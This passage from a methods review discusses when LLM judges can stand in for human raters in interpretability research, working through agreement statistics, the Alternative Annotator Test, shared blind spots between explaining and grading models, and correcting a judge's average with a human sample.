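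*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) compared an LLM judge with people on descriptions of a language model's subnetworks. Some language models send each token to only a few of their many subnetworks, and the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 describe when each one is used. GPT-5.6 Luna, a model from another company, then read a description and a passage with highlighted tokens, and judged whether any of those tokens fitted the description in context.

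Two people did the same task for 150 passages, six for each of 25 subnetworks:

| | Human–human | Human–model |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer | 81% | 86% |
| Kappa | 0.49 | 0.60 |

Lasy and colleagues conclude that the judge is a practical and reliable substitute for people. The figures are encouraging, but in a study this size, finding no significant difference is weak evidence that the two are equivalent. The reported uncertainty for each kappa is about 0.15, which is larger than the gap between the two kappas, so the judge could be somewhat worse than a second person or considerably better. All the passages also come from one layer of one model.

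Agreement is a strange thing to measure here, because the record shows whether the model sent each highlighted token to the subnetwork. Scoring the people against that record would have shown whether they could use the descriptions as well as GPT-5.6 Luna could, which someone who wants to understand the model needs to know.

### A 97% match and a correlation of 0.74

*C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares human predictions with those of an LLM judge, GPT-5-mini, and reports two results that seem to conflict. Three people explained 30 SAE features and made predictions about 15 new passages for each. On average, they matched the judge on 97.3% of predictions. But when the researchers scored each feature by the share of predictions that were correct, the correlation between the human and model scores averaged only 0.74, and ranged from 0.63 to 0.86 for the three people.

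Both can be true because nearly all the scores were high. Each person made 450 predictions, so a 97.3% match leaves about 12 differences. Suppose those 12 fall on 12 different features, and that the numbers of correct predictions out of 15 are:

| Person | Model | Features |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | 10 |
| 14 | 14 | 3 |
| 13 | 13 | 4 |
| 12 | 12 | 1 |
| 15 | 14 | 3 |
| 14 | 15 | 3 |
| 14 | 13 | 3 |
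| 13 | 14 | 3 |

The judgements agree in 438 of 450 cases, or 97.3%, and the correlation between the scores is 0.74. The features' scores differ by only a prediction or two, so a single disagreement can change their order. If the scores had been spread evenly from 1 to 15, the same 12 disagreements would have given a correlation of about 0.99.

The 97.3% suggests that the judge can replace a person for a single prediction, though many predictions are easy. In one of the paper's examples, the feature responds to words for round shapes, and 9 of the 15 passages mention nothing round. The 0.74 measures how well the judge can tell which features are clearer, and the judge is much less dependable at that task.

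Jin and colleagues mainly use the judge to compare types of SAE, averaging the scores of 128 features per SAE. Averaging removes much of the noise, but the best four of the five types scored between 0.912 and 0.924. A stronger judge, GPT-5, ranked the five types in the same order. Yet when the researchers retrained those four types from five random starting points, all four averaged between 0.930 and 0.931. The differences between them are probably meaningless, and a study with three people and 30 features can't confirm differences that small.

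### The alternative annotator test

A high agreement score doesn't by itself show that a model can replace human raters. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a rule for deciding when it can. The rule compares the model with one of the raters, and tests whether the model's answers match the other raters' answers at least as well as that rater's do. It needs at least three people and ideally 50 to 100 items that they have all judged.

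1. Leave out one rater.
2. On each item, compare how well the model and the left-out rater each agree with the remaining raters. Either can win, or they can tie.
3. Calculate how often the model wins or ties, and how often the person does.
4. Test whether the model's rate is higher than the person's rate minus an allowance, ε (epsilon).
5. Repeat for every rater. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

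The allowance exists because the model is cheaper and faster, so users may accept a slightly worse judge. Calderon and colleagues suggest setting it at 0.2 when the human raters are experts, 0.15 when they are skilled annotators and 0.1 when they are crowdworkers.

Suppose three people judge 100 feature descriptions. With the first person left out, the model wins 8 times, the person wins 12 times and they tie on 80. Ties count for both, so the model's rate is 0.88 and the person's is 0.92. With the allowance of 0.2 used for experts, the model has to beat 0.72, and it does (p < 0.001). With the allowance of 0.1 used for crowdworkers, it has to beat 0.82, and the result is inconclusive (p = 0.09). The same answers would therefore justify replacing an expert but not a crowdworker. The larger allowance for experts makes sense if the aim is to save money, since experts cost more, but a researcher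 who used experts because mistakes would be serious should choose a smaller one.

The test improves on reporting agreement and calling it comparable, but RouterInterp couldn't have used it with only two raters per passage. It also treats the other raters as the standard, so it can't detect errors that the model shares with them, and a model can pass easily when the raters are unreliable.

Testing an LLM judge against human judges also costs money. If three people each make 100 judgements of 30 seconds, the test takes two and a half hours of their time in total. If they each judge 100 circuit components at the assumed 10 minutes per component, it takes 50 hours, almost as long as having two experts judge all 163 components in Khan and colleagues' benchmark. For circuits, then, an LLM judge saves effort only if researchers then use it for many more claims of the same kind.

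### Models that write and grade explanations

The case for replacing people with a language model is strongest when there are many simple judgements to make. Jin and colleagues' main comparison needed 38,400 predictions, covering 20 SAEs with 128 features each and 15 predictions per feature. Each person in their user study made 450 predictions, while the automatic evaluation took about 10 minutes per SAE. A model doesn't get tired, and another team can repeat its judgements with the same instructions. Without a model, the realistic options are often to use crowdworkers who spend one second on each image or to do no evaluation.

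The main objection to replacing human judges with language models is that these models already write many of the explanations. If they also grade them, an explanation can score well without any person understanding it. Paulo and Belrose similarly object that automatic scores don't separate how interpretable a feature is from how well the explaining and predicting models perform.

In *RouterInterp*, each description draws on up to 45 SAE features. Going from 25 features to 45 made the descriptions about 90 tokens longer and raised the score by about 0.03. The scoring model can easily check a passage against a long list of unrelated patterns. A person might do worse with the longer version, and the score would not measure that. Lasy and colleagues stopped at 45 partly to keep the descriptions readable, a limit they had to choose themselves because the scores were still rising.

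Models may also miss the same things. If the model writing a description overlooks a grammatical pattern and describes the topic of the passages, a grading model with the same tendency will rate the description as reasonable. Using models from different companies, as Lasy and colleagues did, should help, but Gun's four language models missed the same loan limits for reasons unrelated to who built them.

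Shared blind spots matter less when researchers can check a grader's answers against the model under study, as they do when the grader predicts which passages activate a feature. A false description will usually produce wrong predictions, even if the grader rates it highly. When a grader reads a description of a circuit and judges whether the evidence supports it, there may be nothing to check the verdict against, so shared blind spots directly affect the result. A grader may also have read about the circuit during training, as Claude had with the IOI circuit.

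Researchers can combine model and human judgements by having a model judge every item, having people judge a random sample, and using the sample to correct the model's average. Suppose an LLM judge accepts the descriptions of 70% of an SAE's 16,384 features. People then check the descriptions of 300 features chosen at random from the full set. On those 300, the judge accepts 72% and the people accept 64%. The judge's acceptance rate on the sample is 8 percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate for all the features is 62%.

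If the people and the judge disagree on 14% of the sample, the margin of error is about 4 points. Without the judge, the same 300 human verdicts would give a margin of about 5.4 points, and people would have to check roughly 520 features to reduce it to 4. At the MILANNOTATIONS rate, with three people per feature, checking 300 features costs $72 and takes seven and a half hours. The correction applies only to the average, so a person still has to check any individual description that someone wants to rely on.
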